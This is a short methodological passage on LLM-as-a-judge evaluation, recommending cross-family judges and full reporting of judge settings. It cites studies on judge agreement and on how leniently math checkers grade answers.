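A second judge from another model family can reveal errors that are specific to the first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* used only one family, so it can't separate that family's errors from those of language models in general. Disagreement between two judges, as with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B, is a clear sign that the result depends on the grader. Agreement is weaker evidence, because judges share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. In Baghel and colleagues' tests on the "somewhat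 implausible" sentences, a majority vote among the six better judge setups was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the best setup alone.

A published result should name the judge and give its version, prompt, reasoning setting and acceptance threshold. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better system or a more lenient judge. This applies even when the judge is a simple program. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, which were all rewritten versions of the reference answers.
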